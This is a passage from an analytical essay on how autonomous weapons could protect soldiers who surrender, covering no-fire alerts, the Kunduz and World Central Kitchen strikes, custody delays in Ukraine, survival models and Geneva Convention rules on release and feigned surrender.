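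Small drone teams are harder to reach because there may be many of them, from different units, each with its own pilot and screen. Shared digital maps help a lot. Kostiuk and colleagues describe Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines data from many sources and helps units coordinate. A no-fire area drawn once in such a system could appear on hundreds of screens. But a pilot chasing a target through a video feed may not be looking at the map, so the warning should appear in the video itself.

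Other autonomous weapons pose the hardest problem, because there is no pilot to warn. They must receive the no-fire area in a form their software can read, and the jamming that delayed the alert may also block this update. A second weapon with an outdated map could then kill someone a few minutes after the first had detected their surrender and held fire.

A weapon that detects a surrender could send a short "hold fire" message directly to neighbouring weapons, which might get through even when the alert to headquarters failed. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a weapon 200 metres away receives a signal 2,500 times stronger than a headquarters ten kilometres away does. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukrainian units commonly fly three to eight drones together using coordination software, though reliable communication remains a constraint. The message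 would protect the person only from weapons that were already nearby and used the same system. The force would also have to authenticate it, or the enemy could broadcast the same message to stop an attack.

A stricter approach would give each autonomous weapon permission to attack people for a limited time, perhaps fifteen minutes, and renew it only when the weapon downloaded the latest no-fire areas. A weapon that lost contact would stop attacking people when its permission ran out. This would close most of the gap, since no weapon could attack people using a map more than fifteen minutes old. It would also remove much of the advantage that Sparrow described, because continuous jamming would soon make the weapon useless. An army that refused the limit would be accepting that some of its weapons will attack without current information about who has surrendered.

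A less restrictive version would apply the limit only to attacks on people, or only where the force expects surrenders, such as around an encircled enemy unit. Even so, fifteen minutes is a long time for someone standing in the open, so each weapon would still need to recognise surrender for itself.

### Kunduz: a list that nobody checked in time

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked the trauma hospital of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. MSF had last sent the hospital's coordinates to American and Afghan officials four days earlier. A hospital should be much easier to protect than a man walking across a field, because it doesn't move.

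In an investigation published in April 2016, US Central Command found that the hospital was on the American no-strike list, a database of places that forces must not attack. The crew did not have the list. They had taken off early for an emergency, without the normal briefing, and a communications fault in flight then stopped them from sending video or exchanging electronic messages. They were looking for a different building that the Taliban had reportedly occupied. When they entered its coordinates, the aircraft's sensors pointed at an open field, so they searched nearby for a building that fitted the description and chose the hospital.

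The mistake could still have been corrected about a minute before firing, when the crew radioed headquarters at Bagram that they were about to attack and gave the hospital's coordinates. Headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched an entry on it.

MSF telephoned during the attack. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, said that an officer took the call at 02:20, twelve minutes after the firing began, and that headquarters did not understand what had happened until 02:37. By then the gunship had stopped firing. According to MSF's review, the attack lasted about an hour. In both accounts, a correct message from the people under fire reached the right army but did not stop the attack.

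MSF considered the military's investigation of itself insufficient and called for an independent one. It also argued that a force with a faulty communications system and no access to its no-strike list should not have been attacking. Essentially the same argument supports making a weapon's permission to attack expire when it can't get an up-to-date list.

The step that failed was comparing the target with the list. Software could do this in a fraction of a second, and in this case it would have had the right coordinates. A handoff should include such a check at the moment of firing, with the attack blocked by default. Sending everyone a list and relying on them to remember it is too weak a safeguard, particularly when the newest entry is four minutes old instead of four days.

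### The World Central Kitchen convoy: a plan that stopped short

The Israeli attack on a World Central Kitchen convoy in Gaza on 1 April 2024 is closer to the problem of a moving person. The food charity had coordinated its movements with the Israeli military. After its staff delivered aid to a warehouse, a drone fired three missiles at their three cars in about four minutes, killing seven people. Survivors of the first strike moved to another car, which the drone then attacked.

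The Israeli military published its findings four days later. It said the drone team had seen a gunman on one of the aid trucks and then believed that Hamas fighters were in the cars. The team mistook a bag for a gun, and the drone's camera could not pick out the charity's logo on the car roofs at night. The officers responsible had not seen the plan for the aid workers to continue by car. The military called the strikes a grave mistake that broke its own procedures, dismissed two officers and reprimanded three senior commanders.

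World Central Kitchen replied that the military could not credibly investigate its own failure, and asked for an independent commission. Its founder, José Andrés, said the drone had attacked the convoy systematically, car by car. The Australian government appointed Mark Binskin, a former head of its armed forces, to review the case. He concluded that the Israelis had not knowingly targeted the charity, and attributed the attack to failures in their controls and to mistaken identification, probably made worse by confirmation bias.

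According to the Israeli account, the information reached the officials who coordinated with aid groups but not the officers controlling the drone. The same failure could happen in a handoff if an alert reached the prisoner-of-war staff while the drone units kept using an outdated map. The alert should therefore go to the people who control weapons and the people who arrange custody at the same time. Headquarters should also ask each unit to confirm that it has the no-fire area, and call again if a unit doesn't reply.

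Getting the plan to the officers might not have saved the convoy. They thought they were watching gunmen, and even with the plan they might have concluded that Hamas had taken over the cars. An officer who sees a no-fire area around an enemy soldier could similarly decide that the surrender is a trick and override the block. If a second officer from outside the unit that wants to fire had to approve the override, the decision would at least involve someone who had not spent the last half hour following the target.

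## Waiting for the custody team: time and danger

Even if every weapon on the alerting side holds its fire, the surrendering person must still survive until the custody team reaches him. During the wait, headquarters receives the alert, an officer decides whether to send a team, and the team assembles, travels and makes contact with the person. The table uses invented times to compare a team one kilometre away with a team fifteen kilometres away, both walking at 3 km/h.

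| Part of the wait | Team 1 km away | Team 15 km away |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the alert | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Deciding | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Assembling the team | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Travelling | 20 minutes | 5 hours |
| Making contact | 4 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Total | 40 minutes | 7 hours |

Preparation can reduce the time needed to make the decision and assemble the force. The quick reaction force that detained two men from a white truck in Iraq in 2007 was already standing by when the call came. But in the seven-hour example, eliminating both delays would save only an hour and a half.

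Some of the delay may be deliberate. A New Zealand military manual that Jasutis and colleagues cite lets a force delay accepting enemy soldiers' surrender until there is a lull in the fighting or more of its own troops arrive.

### How long it takes to reach someone in Ukraine

Along the front in Ukraine, drones can find and attack almost anything that moves in a strip soldiers call the kill zone. It covered 3 to 5 kilometres in 2023 and 2024, according to a Ukrainian drone officer in Euromaidan Press' *Storm a treeline?*. By August 2025 it reached up to 20 kilometres from the front line (Manila Bulletin, 2025). Brigadier General Yevhen Lasiichuk, who commands a Ukrainian corps near Pokrovsk, now puts it at 20 to 25 kilometres on each side and expects 30 by the end of the year (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine's eastern kill zone is 25 km deep*, 2026). *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground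 in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (Myre, 2026) gives a similar range of 10 to 20 miles, or about 16 to 32 kilometres.

A custody team would not always have to cross the whole zone. The Institute for the Study of War describes Russian and Ukrainian positions as intermixed, with no continuous front line, so Ukrainian soldiers may be a kilometre or two from someone who surrenders, though Russian soldiers may be in between. A small position that takes in a prisoner has to guard him until someone can move him to the rear, which could take days.

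The best available guide to these times is how long Ukraine's own wounded wait for evacuation. In Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), the chief doctor of a military hospital in Kharkiv says the average evacuation now takes more than three days. A paramedic told DW that the wounded used to arrive within a few hours. The Kyiv Independent's *In Ukraine's drone-dominated battlefield, critically wounded face slim chance to survive* reports that vehicles cannot get within 10 to 20 kilometres of the most forward positions, and that some soldiers wait more than a month.

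Ground robots can be much quicker when they get through. The leader of one team told The Kyiv Independent that a mission takes from about an hour to a full day. A robot that collected two wounded paratroopers from separate places near Pokrovsk needed about six hours, according to RBC-Ukraine. UNITED24 Media reports that one medical battalion's robots completed six trips in 24 hours in April 2026, and CEPA, an American think tank, describes a robot carrying three wounded soldiers more than 17 kilometres under fire. When a robot can set off matters more than how fast it can drive. Small Wars Journal (2025) reports that units avoid using the robots in daylight, when they are easy to spot, so someone who surrendered at dawn might wait all day for one.

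A deputy commander in Ukraine's 38th Marine Brigade told The Kyiv Independent that robots fail to reach the positions four times out of five. At that rate, if the attempts were independent, three attempts would give only about an even chance that at least one robot got through.

A Finnish experiment produced almost the opposite result. *Feasibility of evacuation from the front line using unmanned ground vehicles* (Halme, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes 44 simulated battles, fought by 470 people, mostly conscripts, in which a platoon defended itself against a mechanised company. The platoon kept three evacuation robots just behind its line in each battle. It lost 53% of them, mainly to enemy fire, but 22 of the 27 evacuations that ended within the time limit succeeded (81%). The simulated robots had only about 500 metres to drive to the collection point, which probably explains much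 of the difference. The Finnish figure may be the better guide for a custody team with a robot close by, but the marine's estimate is more realistic if the robot is 15 kilometres back.

The time a force takes to evacuate its own wounded is only a proxy for the time it would take to collect prisoners. It could overstate the wait, because a healthy prisoner can walk towards the team instead of being carried. It could also understate it, since most armies will take greater risks for their own wounded than for an enemy. The Kharkiv average also leaves out soldiers who died while waiting, because it covers only those who reached the hospital.

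### The search after the boat strike of 30 December 2025

One recent case has a precise timeline from alert to arrival, although it happened at sea. On 30 December 2025 the US military attacked three boats in the eastern Pacific that it accused of smuggling drugs. The first attack killed three people on one boat. Southern Command, the US headquarters responsible for the operation, later confirmed to The Intercept (2026) that the eight people on the other two had jumped overboard before further attacks sank the boats.

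Southern Command said it had "immediately notified" the US Coast Guard about the eight shipwrecked people. It reported people who needed collecting to an organisation that could collect them, which is what an autonomous weapon would have to do in a handoff. However, no account describes the eight as surrendering, and the weapons were not reported to be autonomous. Many legal experts also consider the whole campaign of boat strikes illegal.

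The times below come from the Coast Guard's timeline in The Intercept's *U.S. Sent a Rescue Plane for Boat Strike Survivors* (2026).

| Pacific time | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December, 13:40 | The Coast Guard receives the report | 0 |
| 31 December, 06:44 | A container ship reaches the last known position and finds nothing | 17 h 4 min |
| 31 December, 09:19 | A search plane leaves Sacramento, California | 19 h 39 min |
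| 1 January, 07:33 | The plane leaves Costa Rica after refuelling and crew rest | 41 h 53 min |
| 1 January, 10:18 | The plane reaches the search area | 44 h 38 min |

The Coast Guard gave up the search on 2 January without finding survivors or debris, and a US official said the men were presumed dead. Nobody outside the US military knows exactly when the strike happened. Airwars' *How flight tracking data explains failed maritime rescue efforts* (2026), which reconstructed the plane's route from public data, estimates that 39 to 47 hours passed between the strike and the earliest realistic start of an air search.

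The men almost certainly didn't live that long. They were in nine-foot seas and 40-knot winds. William Baumgartner, a retired Coast Guard admiral, estimated in The Intercept's *The U.S. Is Leaving Boat Strike Survivors to Drown* (2026) that without life jackets they might have died within about 30 minutes.

In *Coast Guard suspends search for individuals in the Pacific Ocean* (2026), the U.S. Coast Guard blamed distance, which left it with "extremely limited" aircraft and ships. Distance did limit them, but the last leg from Costa Rica took only 2 hours and 45 minutes. Most of the 45 hours went on finding a plane, getting it to Central America and resting its crew, all of which the US could have done before the attack. Even a plane waiting in Costa Rica would probably have come too late for men with half an hour to live. Only a ship or aircraft already near the boats could have given them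 much of a chance.

A US official asked The Intercept why, after months of such attacks, nobody had stationed rescue aircraft closer. The same official said Southern Command "doesn't want these people alive", which the command dismissed as speculative. The US had already rescued two survivors of a strike in October 2025 and sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador. On 23 January 2026 the Coast Guard received another report of one person in the water. Its plane took about 17 hours to arrive, searched for an hour and left for fuel. It came back 51 hours after the first call, and that person is also presumed dead. The Boston Globe's *Two survivors left at sea after US attacks boat in Pacific* (2026) reported in May that survivors had been lost at sea in all but two cases.

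An army planning to use autonomous weapons against people could avoid this failure by placing custody teams before it launches the weapons, and by not attacking where no team could arrive in time. The second rule would make the weapons much less useful to armies, which want them partly for places their soldiers can't reach.

### Fire from the person's own army

On land, a surrendering person may be in most danger from the side he is leaving. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone kills own soldier attempting to surrender to Ukraine* (2025) cites Ukrainian forces' report that a Russian drone killed a Russian soldier near Orikhiv on 20 October 2025 before he had finished surrendering. *Occupiers killed their own soldiers who tried to surrender* (2026), from the Ukrainian military's news agency, ArmyInform, reports that a Russian drone hit one of two Russians near Chasiv Yar as they walked towards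 Ukrainian positions with their hands raised and a Ukrainian drone overhead.

In another case, four Russians came out of a dugout and followed orders from a loudspeaker on a Ukrainian drone. A Russian drone struck them on the way, and only two survived, according to ArmyInform's *Our drone took prisoners — a Russian one killed them* (2026). ArmyInform's *Russians attempted to kill their own soldiers who decided to surrender* (2026) reports that two other men came under artillery fire as well as drone attacks. One of them, who had followed a Ukrainian drone, described the attack after he was taken prisoner. In Euromaidan Press' *Russian soldiers shelled by own forces while surrendering in Donetsk*, a Ukrainian brigade similarly reports deaths from Russian artillery.

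All of these reports come from the Ukrainian military. Like the published surrender videos, they make it very likely that such cases happen but can't show how often. It is also hard to tell from footage what the Russian pilots knew. In The Kyiv Independent's *Russia accidentally kills its own soldiers while violating Easter truce* (2026), a Ukrainian brigade says Russian forces accidentally killed three of their own men while attacking an evacuation of wounded soldiers.

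Men walking in the open beneath an enemy drone are easy to notice. If a weapon detects someone surrendering near his own troops, it should probably first send him into shelter, and keep some distance from him if it can still see the shelter's entrance.

### Other dangers during the wait

A no-fire area doesn't remove the danger to a person who has surrendered, because the side accepting the surrender may still be fighting his comrades nearby. Jasutis and colleagues compare a person caught in this crossfire to a wounded soldier, whom nobody may attack but whom medics can reach only when it is safe.

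Mines threaten both the surrendering person and the custody team. Drones and artillery can scatter mines from a distance, so a path that was clear when the alert arrived may not be clear an hour later. A drone can check the route ahead, but it may miss a small mine in grass or snow.

Wounds can kill someone before any team could reach them. A Ukrainian medic estimated in The Kyiv Independent that 80% of the soldiers who might have lived with timely evacuation died at the front. Faster help would not save everyone, though. In a study that Halme and colleagues cite, 87.3% of battlefield deaths happened before the casualty reached a medical facility, but about three-quarters of those casualties had wounds that nobody could have survived. The rest, roughly a fifth of all the deaths, might have lived with better or faster care.

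A tourniquet stops bleeding, but a person who wears one too long can lose the limb, and cold weather shortens the safe time. Reuters describes a soldier who reached the Kharkiv hospital after wearing one for more than two months. A surrendering person may have nobody beside him who can apply one.

The winter of 2025–26 was Ukraine's coldest since 2010, with temperatures below −20°C, according to the UN Human Rights Office's *Attacks against Ukraine's energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026). Some people are already short of water when they surrender, as the prisoners near Pokrovsk were.

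Supplies can reach people before a team does. In Euromaidan Press' *Wounded warriors can wait months for evacuation*, soldiers say that heavy drones bring food and water to wounded men trapped at the front. The same drones could drop a blanket, water and a dressing to a surrendering person. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte wondered in Articles of War whether Ukraine might owe such airdrops to Russians who had surrendered to a drone but couldn't move. The deliveries to wounded soldiers show that these airdrops are technically possible, though whether Ukraine owes them remains an open question.

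### Killings by captors

The arrival of the custody team ends the wait, but some prisoners are in danger from their captors. The UN Human Rights Office has verified that Russian forces have executed 129 Ukrainian prisoners of war and others who were out of the fight since February 2022, at least 16 of them between mid-November 2025 and January 2026 (*UN report details increase in civilian deaths amid systematic strikes*, 2026). The total of 129 is far below the Ukrainian figure of at least 345, but it is a minimum because it covers only cases that UN staff could verify.

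Al Jazeera's *Russia accelerating executions of Ukrainian POWs* covers an earlier UN report on 79 executions in 24 incidents after August 2024. The UN monitors found that Russian troops had shot many of the victims on the spot, after they surrendered or while they were in custody.

Ukrainian forces have killed prisoners as well. The same UN report documents their execution of a wounded Russian who could not fight. UN monitors have attributed at least 26 killings of captured or wounded Russians to Ukrainian soldiers since the full-scale invasion began. About half of the Russian prisoners the UN interviewed for its 2026 report described torture or ill-treatment, mostly during capture and on the way to official detention sites.

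A weapon that is still overhead when the custody team arrives should keep recording until the team has led the person away. Soldiers who know a camera is on them may behave better, but only if someone outside their unit can see the recording.

### A simple model of the danger

The cost of a longer wait depends on how dangerous each hour is. Suppose the danger rate is constant at 0.2 per hour. In any one minute the person then has about a 1 in 300 chance of dying, and over a full hour about 18%. His chance of surviving the wait is:

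survival = e^(−danger rate × hours)

Here e is about 2.718. For a two-hour wait, the exponent is −0.2 × 2 = −0.4, so the chance of survival is 67%.

| Wait | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 94% |
| 40 minutes | 88% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 6 hours | 30% |
| 7 hours | 25% |

The rate of 0.2 is invented, and nobody has the data to measure the real one. For a rough comparison, Euromaidan Press estimates that 60 to 70% of the Russian soldiers who try to infiltrate Ukrainian lines die before they get there. If the journey took eight hours, a 65% death rate would correspond to a danger rate of about 0.13 per hour. The journey may well take longer, which would lower the rate. Ukrainian forces are also trying to kill those soldiers, which they should not do to someone who has surrendered.

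Should the person walk to the custody team instead? Suppose the nearest safe position is 5 kilometres away and he walks at 3 km/h. He needs 1 hour and 40 minutes. If walking in the open doubles the danger rate to 0.4 per hour, he has a 51% chance of arriving alive:

e^(−0.4 × 1.67) ≈ 0.51

Waiting 3 hours and 20 minutes gives him the same 51% as walking. He should stay where he is if the team will arrive sooner than that, and otherwise walk. A six-hour wait gives him only 30%.

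The break-even wait of 3 hours and 20 minutes is the walking time multiplied by two, because walking is twice as dangerous as staying put. The absolute level of danger cancels out, so an officer needs to know only how much more dangerous it is to walk through the area than to stay put. If walking were three times as dangerous, the break-even wait would be five hours.

The person and the team could also meet halfway. If both set out at once at 3 km/h, they would meet after 50 minutes, and his chance of survival would rise to about 72%. But the soldiers would share the danger, and the model doesn't include their deaths.

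The formula also leaves out many other factors. The danger is rarely constant. The first minutes may be the worst if his own side has just seen him raise his hands, and darkness may help him later. The formula assumes that walking slowly multiplies the risk from mines, but that risk depends on how far he walks and where. Cold and thirst do more harm as the hours pass, while severe bleeding may kill within minutes. Someone with a broken leg can't choose to walk. The calculation also assumes that the officer knows when the team will arrive, but Ukrainian officers told The Kyiv Independent that commanders often can't say whether an evacuation will happen.

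An average danger rate can also mislead. Suppose half of the people waiting are in a good dugout with a rate of 0.05 per hour, and the other half are in the open with a rate of 0.35. After six hours, about 43% would be alive, compared with 30% if everyone faced the average rate of 0.2. Nearly three-quarters of those in the dugouts would survive, but only about one in eight of those in the open. Finding cover could therefore save more lives than a faster team, and within a minute of pausing its attack, a drone with a loudspeaker can broadcast an instruction to take cover.

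### What it costs to watch someone

A small drone can't stay through most of these waits. If it has 40 minutes' endurance and flies 10 minutes each way, it can watch the person for 20 minutes. A two-hour watch therefore takes six sorties, or four hours of flying. Two drones taking turns would have no time between flights to change batteries, so the force would need at least three.

The number of sorties rises quickly with distance. If the flight takes 15 minutes each way, each drone has only 10 minutes on station, and the same two-hour watch takes 12 sorties. If the flight takes 20 minutes each way, the drone has no time on station. A one-way attack drone doesn't have to save power for the trip home, so in the original example it could watch for 30 minutes. But the force would lose every drone it sent, which means four drones for a two-hour watch.

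The enemy will also shoot down some of the drones. If one sortie in ten lost its drone, the chance of completing all six sorties without a loss would be 53%. Each loss would leave the surrendering person unwatched until the next drone arrived, and his own army might find him by tracking the flights back and forth.

One drone visit an hour, with 20 minutes on station, would use less drone time than a continuous watch, but it would leave gaps of 40 minutes, long enough for a man to walk more than 3 kilometres. Such gaps might be acceptable if he were in a dugout and had agreed to stay there, but not if he were in open country.

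Six sorties mean five changes of drone, and each change is a weak point in a continuous watch. The new drone has to find the same man and recognise him as the one who surrendered, perhaps among others who haven't. The old drone should therefore stay until its replacement has him in view, which uses up some of the 20 minutes. If the drones overlapped for four minutes at each change, each replacement would add only 16 minutes of watching time, and the two-hour watch would need eight sorties instead of six.

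## Taking custody, or releasing people nobody can reach

When a custody team reaches someone who has surrendered, the soldiers first cover him with their weapons and tell him what to do. The US Marine Corps teaches its officers to remember the next steps as STRESS: search, tag, report, evacuate, segregate and safeguard. Jasutis and colleagues reproduce the list from a training handout. Tagging means attaching a label that records who captured the prisoner, where and when. Segregating means keeping groups of prisoners apart, usually officers from their men, so that they can't organise resistance together.

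| Step | What a drone or ground robot can do | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | Watch him, and threaten him if armed | Responding with less than lethal force |
| Instruct | Use a loudspeaker, a note or simple movements | Answering questions and calming him down |
| Search | Film him as he opens his coat and empties his pockets | Checking his body and clothing by hand |
| Restrain | Nothing reliable | Tying his hands |
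| Tag and report | Record his face, the place and the time | Labelling him and what he carried |
| Segregate | Send people to different spots | Keeping them there |
| Evacuate | Guide someone who can walk, or carry a wounded person | Loading the wounded person onto the robot |
| Safeguard | Warn of danger and bring water or a dressing | Treating wounds and providing shelter |

It would be safer to leave prisoners unbound until soldiers have them under cover, even though a drone could drop plastic ties and tell one prisoner to bind another. A man with bound hands can't easily crawl, dress a wound or throw himself into a ditch.

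Body armour creates a similar problem. The surrendering soldier has to open or remove his vest to show that he isn't hiding explosives. Article 18 of the Third Geneva Convention, the 1949 treaty on prisoners of war, lets prisoners keep their helmets and other protective equipment. A machine that told him to leave the vest behind and then walk two kilometres under shellfire would take away protection he needed. The machine should have him show what is underneath and then put the vest back on.

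### Three captures with ground robots

Lisunova's article does not date the captures it attributes to Ukrainian robots, but other reports do, and they describe who did each part of the work.

In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade attacked a Russian position in the Kharkiv region with drones and ground robots. A robot fired a rocket and broadcast "Surrender or die", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Seventeen Russians came out with their hands up, and an aerial drone guided them to Ukrainian soldiers, who took them prisoner. According to a statement quoted in Defense One (2026), apparently about the same operation, the survivors gave up because another robot was approaching their wrecked dugout. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that infantry entered the position only after the surrender.

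The second case comes from a video that the robot manufacturer DevDroid released in January 2026. Three Russians walk up to an armed robot one by one, take off their gear and lie down beside it. Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* describes the robot as remotely operated, and the Lowy Institute also calls it remotely piloted, although Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* calls it autonomous. A human operator therefore probably recognised this surrender too, and evidence of an autonomous weapon doing so is probably still missing. The video still shows that a robot can get people to separate from one another, put their equipment aside and lie down, which makes it safer for whoever searches them.

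In March 2026, near Huliaipole in south-eastern Ukraine, Ukrainian soldiers followed directly behind a robot armed with a machine gun. Russians surrendered after it fired at them, apparently without realising it was a robot. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026), the soldiers then covered the men with their weapons and led them into captivity. This is probably the best of the three arrangements, because the robot faced the first danger and people were close enough to take over within minutes. It is also the one in which an army least needs a handoff.

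The Lowy Institute reports that the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov credited unmanned systems with getting more than 100 Russians to lay down their arms that winter. The figure doesn't separate people who surrendered to a machine from those whom drones bombarded until they surrendered to infantry. Charter 97's *Ukrainian Robots Take Russians Captive On Their Own* (2026) reports that one company making ground robots had not expected soldiers to surrender to them, but designers of autonomous weapons should now expect it.

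### When someone has fallen into the enemy's power

A person becomes a prisoner of war when he has "fallen into the power of the enemy". The older Hague rules used the word "capture", and some doubted that this covered soldiers who gave themselves up. Watts (2023), in *The West Point Companion to the ICRC Updated Commentary*, explains that the newer wording is broader and more clearly includes voluntary surrender. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal read it the same way in its 2003 *Naletilić* judgment, which the Case Matrix Network reproduces.

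In Articles of War, Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte point out that the law does not say how close a captor has to be, and argue that a drone operator can exercise enough control from far away. They compare the operator to a single infantryman whose unit sends him to meet a group of Russians and escort them back. Few people would doubt that the Russians had surrendered once they obeyed him. The operator can likewise see the raised hands, acknowledge them and lead the way. In their view, a Russian who comes to the meeting point, raises his hands and follows the drone is already under Ukrainian control.

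They also don't think the drone has to be armed. Twenty Russians could surrender to an unarmed medic, so the law shouldn't stop them from surrendering to an unarmed drone. The drone can't prevent them from escaping, but that is a separate matter.

On the opposing view, surrender is complete only when the person is in physical custody, which a drone can't provide, so it stays pending until he reaches soldiers on the ground. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte concede that this would make little difference to whether Ukraine attacked him, since Ukraine would be unlikely to fire on people following its instructions. But it would greatly affect what Ukraine owed him on the way.

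They list duties to protect, feed, clothe and treat prisoners, citing Articles 26, 27 and 30 of the Third Convention. Those articles are mainly about life in a camp. For someone still on the battlefield, three others matter more:

- **Article 19** requires the captor to evacuate prisoners as soon as possible to a camp out of danger, and not to expose them to unnecessary danger while they wait.
- **Article 20** requires a humane evacuation, with enough food and drinking water and the necessary clothing and medical attention.
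- **Article 42** makes shooting at prisoners who try to escape an extreme measure, and requires a warning first.

Under Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, someone who has signalled surrender and then tries to escape loses his protection from attack. Once he is a prisoner of war, Article 42 of the Third Geneva Convention requires the captor to warn him before shooting, which could save his life within minutes of the surrender. A weapon that can't tell which rule applies should always give the warning.

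Comparing the drone to an infantryman works well for the surrender itself but less well for the care that follows. A small drone can't share water or put on a tourniquet as an infantryman can, although its army could send another drone with supplies. That may be a reason for Ukraine to prepare deliveries in advance, as Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte recommend, rather than to deny that the person is a prisoner.

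### Control without an operator

Their argument depends heavily on the operator, who sees the soldier, answers his signal and chooses where to lead him. An autonomous weapon might do all of this without anyone in its army knowing that the soldier existed.

There is still a case for treating him as a prisoner. Under Article 12 of the Third Geneva Convention, prisoners are in the hands of the enemy state, not of the individuals or units that captured them. He could therefore be in that state's power before any of its soldiers is aware of him. If a man wandered into an enemy base and an automatic gate locked behind him, it would be strange to say that he fell into the enemy's power only when a guard noticed him on a monitor.

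But the base has guards who will find him and food to give him, while an autonomous weapon circling for twenty minutes may only be able to kill him. If the ability to kill a soldier were enough to make him a prisoner of war, every soldier in range of an enemy machine gun would be one. The military ethicist Stephen Coleman, whom Sparrow cites, goes further and holds that there can be no surrender unless a unit can take effective control.

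The arrival of the alert at headquarters is a sensible point for the duties of care to begin. Once officers there have the alert and can direct the weapon, they are in much the same position as a Ukrainian drone operator and can start to arrange water, shelter and a custody team. Before then, nobody can carry out these duties, though the ban on attacking the person surrendering already applies. The duties should begin even if nobody has read the alert, because otherwise an army could postpone them by leaving alerts unopened.

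This is an argument about how the law should apply. No court has decided this, and a lawyer could reasonably argue that a machine's control over a person counts as its state's control from the start.

### Release when no team can come

Jasutis and colleagues set soldiers a test question about prisoners they can't keep. Sixty enemy soldiers surrender to a platoon, which has no room for them in its trenches. Four guards take them to a building 500 metres away. Fighting breaks out, and the platoon commander orders the guards back to their positions. Bringing the prisoners along would expose them to fire, but if the guards leave them in the building, they may rejoin their own army.

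The guards must leave the prisoners there unharmed, even though some may fight again. This answer relies on the *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare*, a Harvard research programme's restatement of the law, which requires a unit that can't escort people to a prisoner-of-war camp to release them unharmed.

Article 41(3) of Additional Protocol I contains a similar treaty rule for people entitled to prisoner-of-war status who have fallen into a force's power under "unusual conditions of combat" that prevent their evacuation. The force must release them and take "all feasible precautions" for their safety.

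When states negotiated Article 41(3), most of them had in mind a long-distance patrol with no means of taking prisoners back. An autonomous weapon far behind enemy lines looks quite similar. But an army that sends hundreds of such weapons to places its soldiers can't reach has made the lack of evacuation a routine part of its plans, which makes it hard to call that condition unusual. The army still needs to release the people it can't collect, since holding them there or killing them would be worse. Article 41(3) is better read as an instruction for an emergency than as permission to plan without custody teams.

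Article 41(3) also covers only people who have already fallen into the force's power. If surrender to a machine isn't complete until soldiers arrive, a person they never reach is protected from attack, but the article doesn't require the force to take precautions for his safety. An army that wanted people to trust its machines would take those precautions anyway.

A force shouldn't release prisoners too early. According to the ICRC's older commentary on Article 19, which Jasutis and colleagues quote, fighting units often lack the means to evacuate prisoners at once, but any delay must be short and the captors must do everything in their power to protect the prisoners meanwhile. Article 19 itself allows a force to keep wounded or sick prisoners in a danger zone temporarily if moving them would be riskier. Under Article 20, prisoners should travel in conditions similar to those of the captor's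 own troops. An army whose own wounded wait three days for a ground robot could argue that a prisoner may have to wait as long, but it would find it harder to defend never sending an available robot for a prisoner.

Someone who has just surrendered may fear being released. A Russian who returns to his unit could face up to ten years in prison for voluntary surrender, and his comrades may have seen him put his hands up. If he can walk, the force should first offer him a route to its own lines. If he declines or can't go, the machine should tell him plainly that nobody is coming and that he is free to leave. It could also point out a safe direction and drop him water. The no-fire area should stay in place long enough for him to get away.

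An officer should decide whether to release a person who has surrendered. If the link is dead and the weapon has to leave because its battery is low, it should give the person the same message and record that it did. It must not use its last minutes of flight to attack him.

### Going back to the fight

Sparrow credits Shane Dunn, of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, with raising the worry that if nobody collects people who surrender to a machine, they may fairly rejoin the fight after a reasonable time, which would make every such surrender look false.

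Rejoining the fight does look lawful. Article 41(3) doesn't make release conditional on staying out of the war. Even a prisoner who escapes from a camp and rejoins his army can't be punished for it if the enemy captures him again, though he does become a lawful target again. Sparrow doesn't say how long a reasonable time is, and a soldier in a trench can't know whether a team is on its way. If the machine announced "wait here until dark", both sides would know how long he was expected to wait.

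The more people the force collects, the fewer can return to the fight. As an invented example, suppose 100 soldiers surrender to autonomous weapons and half of those left uncollected later fight again. If custody teams reach 20 of the 100, 40 return to the fight. If they reach 80, 10 return. A commander who repeatedly faced soldiers who had surrendered and returned would find it hard to persuade his own soldiers to risk their lives for the next alert.

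None of those 40 necessarily committed perfidy. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by gaining his trust in a legal protection with the intention of betraying that trust. A soldier who surrenders sincerely, waits until evening and then walks back to his unit hasn't done this. It would clearly be perfidy if he raised his hands to make the weapon summon a team and then shot the team.

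A soldier who raises his hands only to make the machine go away, and means to fight on tomorrow, is harder to classify. His signal was false from the start, but if he kills someone in an ordinary firefight the next day, his victim didn't die because anyone trusted that signal, so it is doubtful that he killed by perfidy. He might instead wait until the weapon stops attacking and then shoot it down. Sparrow treats resuming the fight after a pretended surrender as unethical and illegal, but Article 37 mentions killing, injuring or capturing an adversary, and destroying a drone is none of these. He certainly loses his protection by firing, but it is less certain that he has violated Article 37.

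So an army can't count on the threat of punishment to stop such tricks, and has to make sure that people who falsely surrender lose something by it. Taking them into custody is the surest way. Where that is impossible, a machine could at least make them leave their weapons behind, and a ground robot could carry off or crush the rifles. The Third Convention also allows parole, in which a captor releases a prisoner who promises not to fight, if the law of the prisoner's country permits it. Some armies, including the American one, forbid their soldiers to accept parole, and a promise made to a drone would be hard to enforce anyway.

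### Feigned surrender and the custody team

Custody teams have good reason to fear a false surrender. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Marines died in at least two ambushes in which Iraqis, some in civilian clothes, pretended to surrender and opened fire as the Marines approached. Jasutis and colleagues report that American soldiers became much more cautious afterwards and far more likely to shoot Iraqis who didn't behave as expected during a surrender, which endangered Iraqis who had no part in the ambushes.

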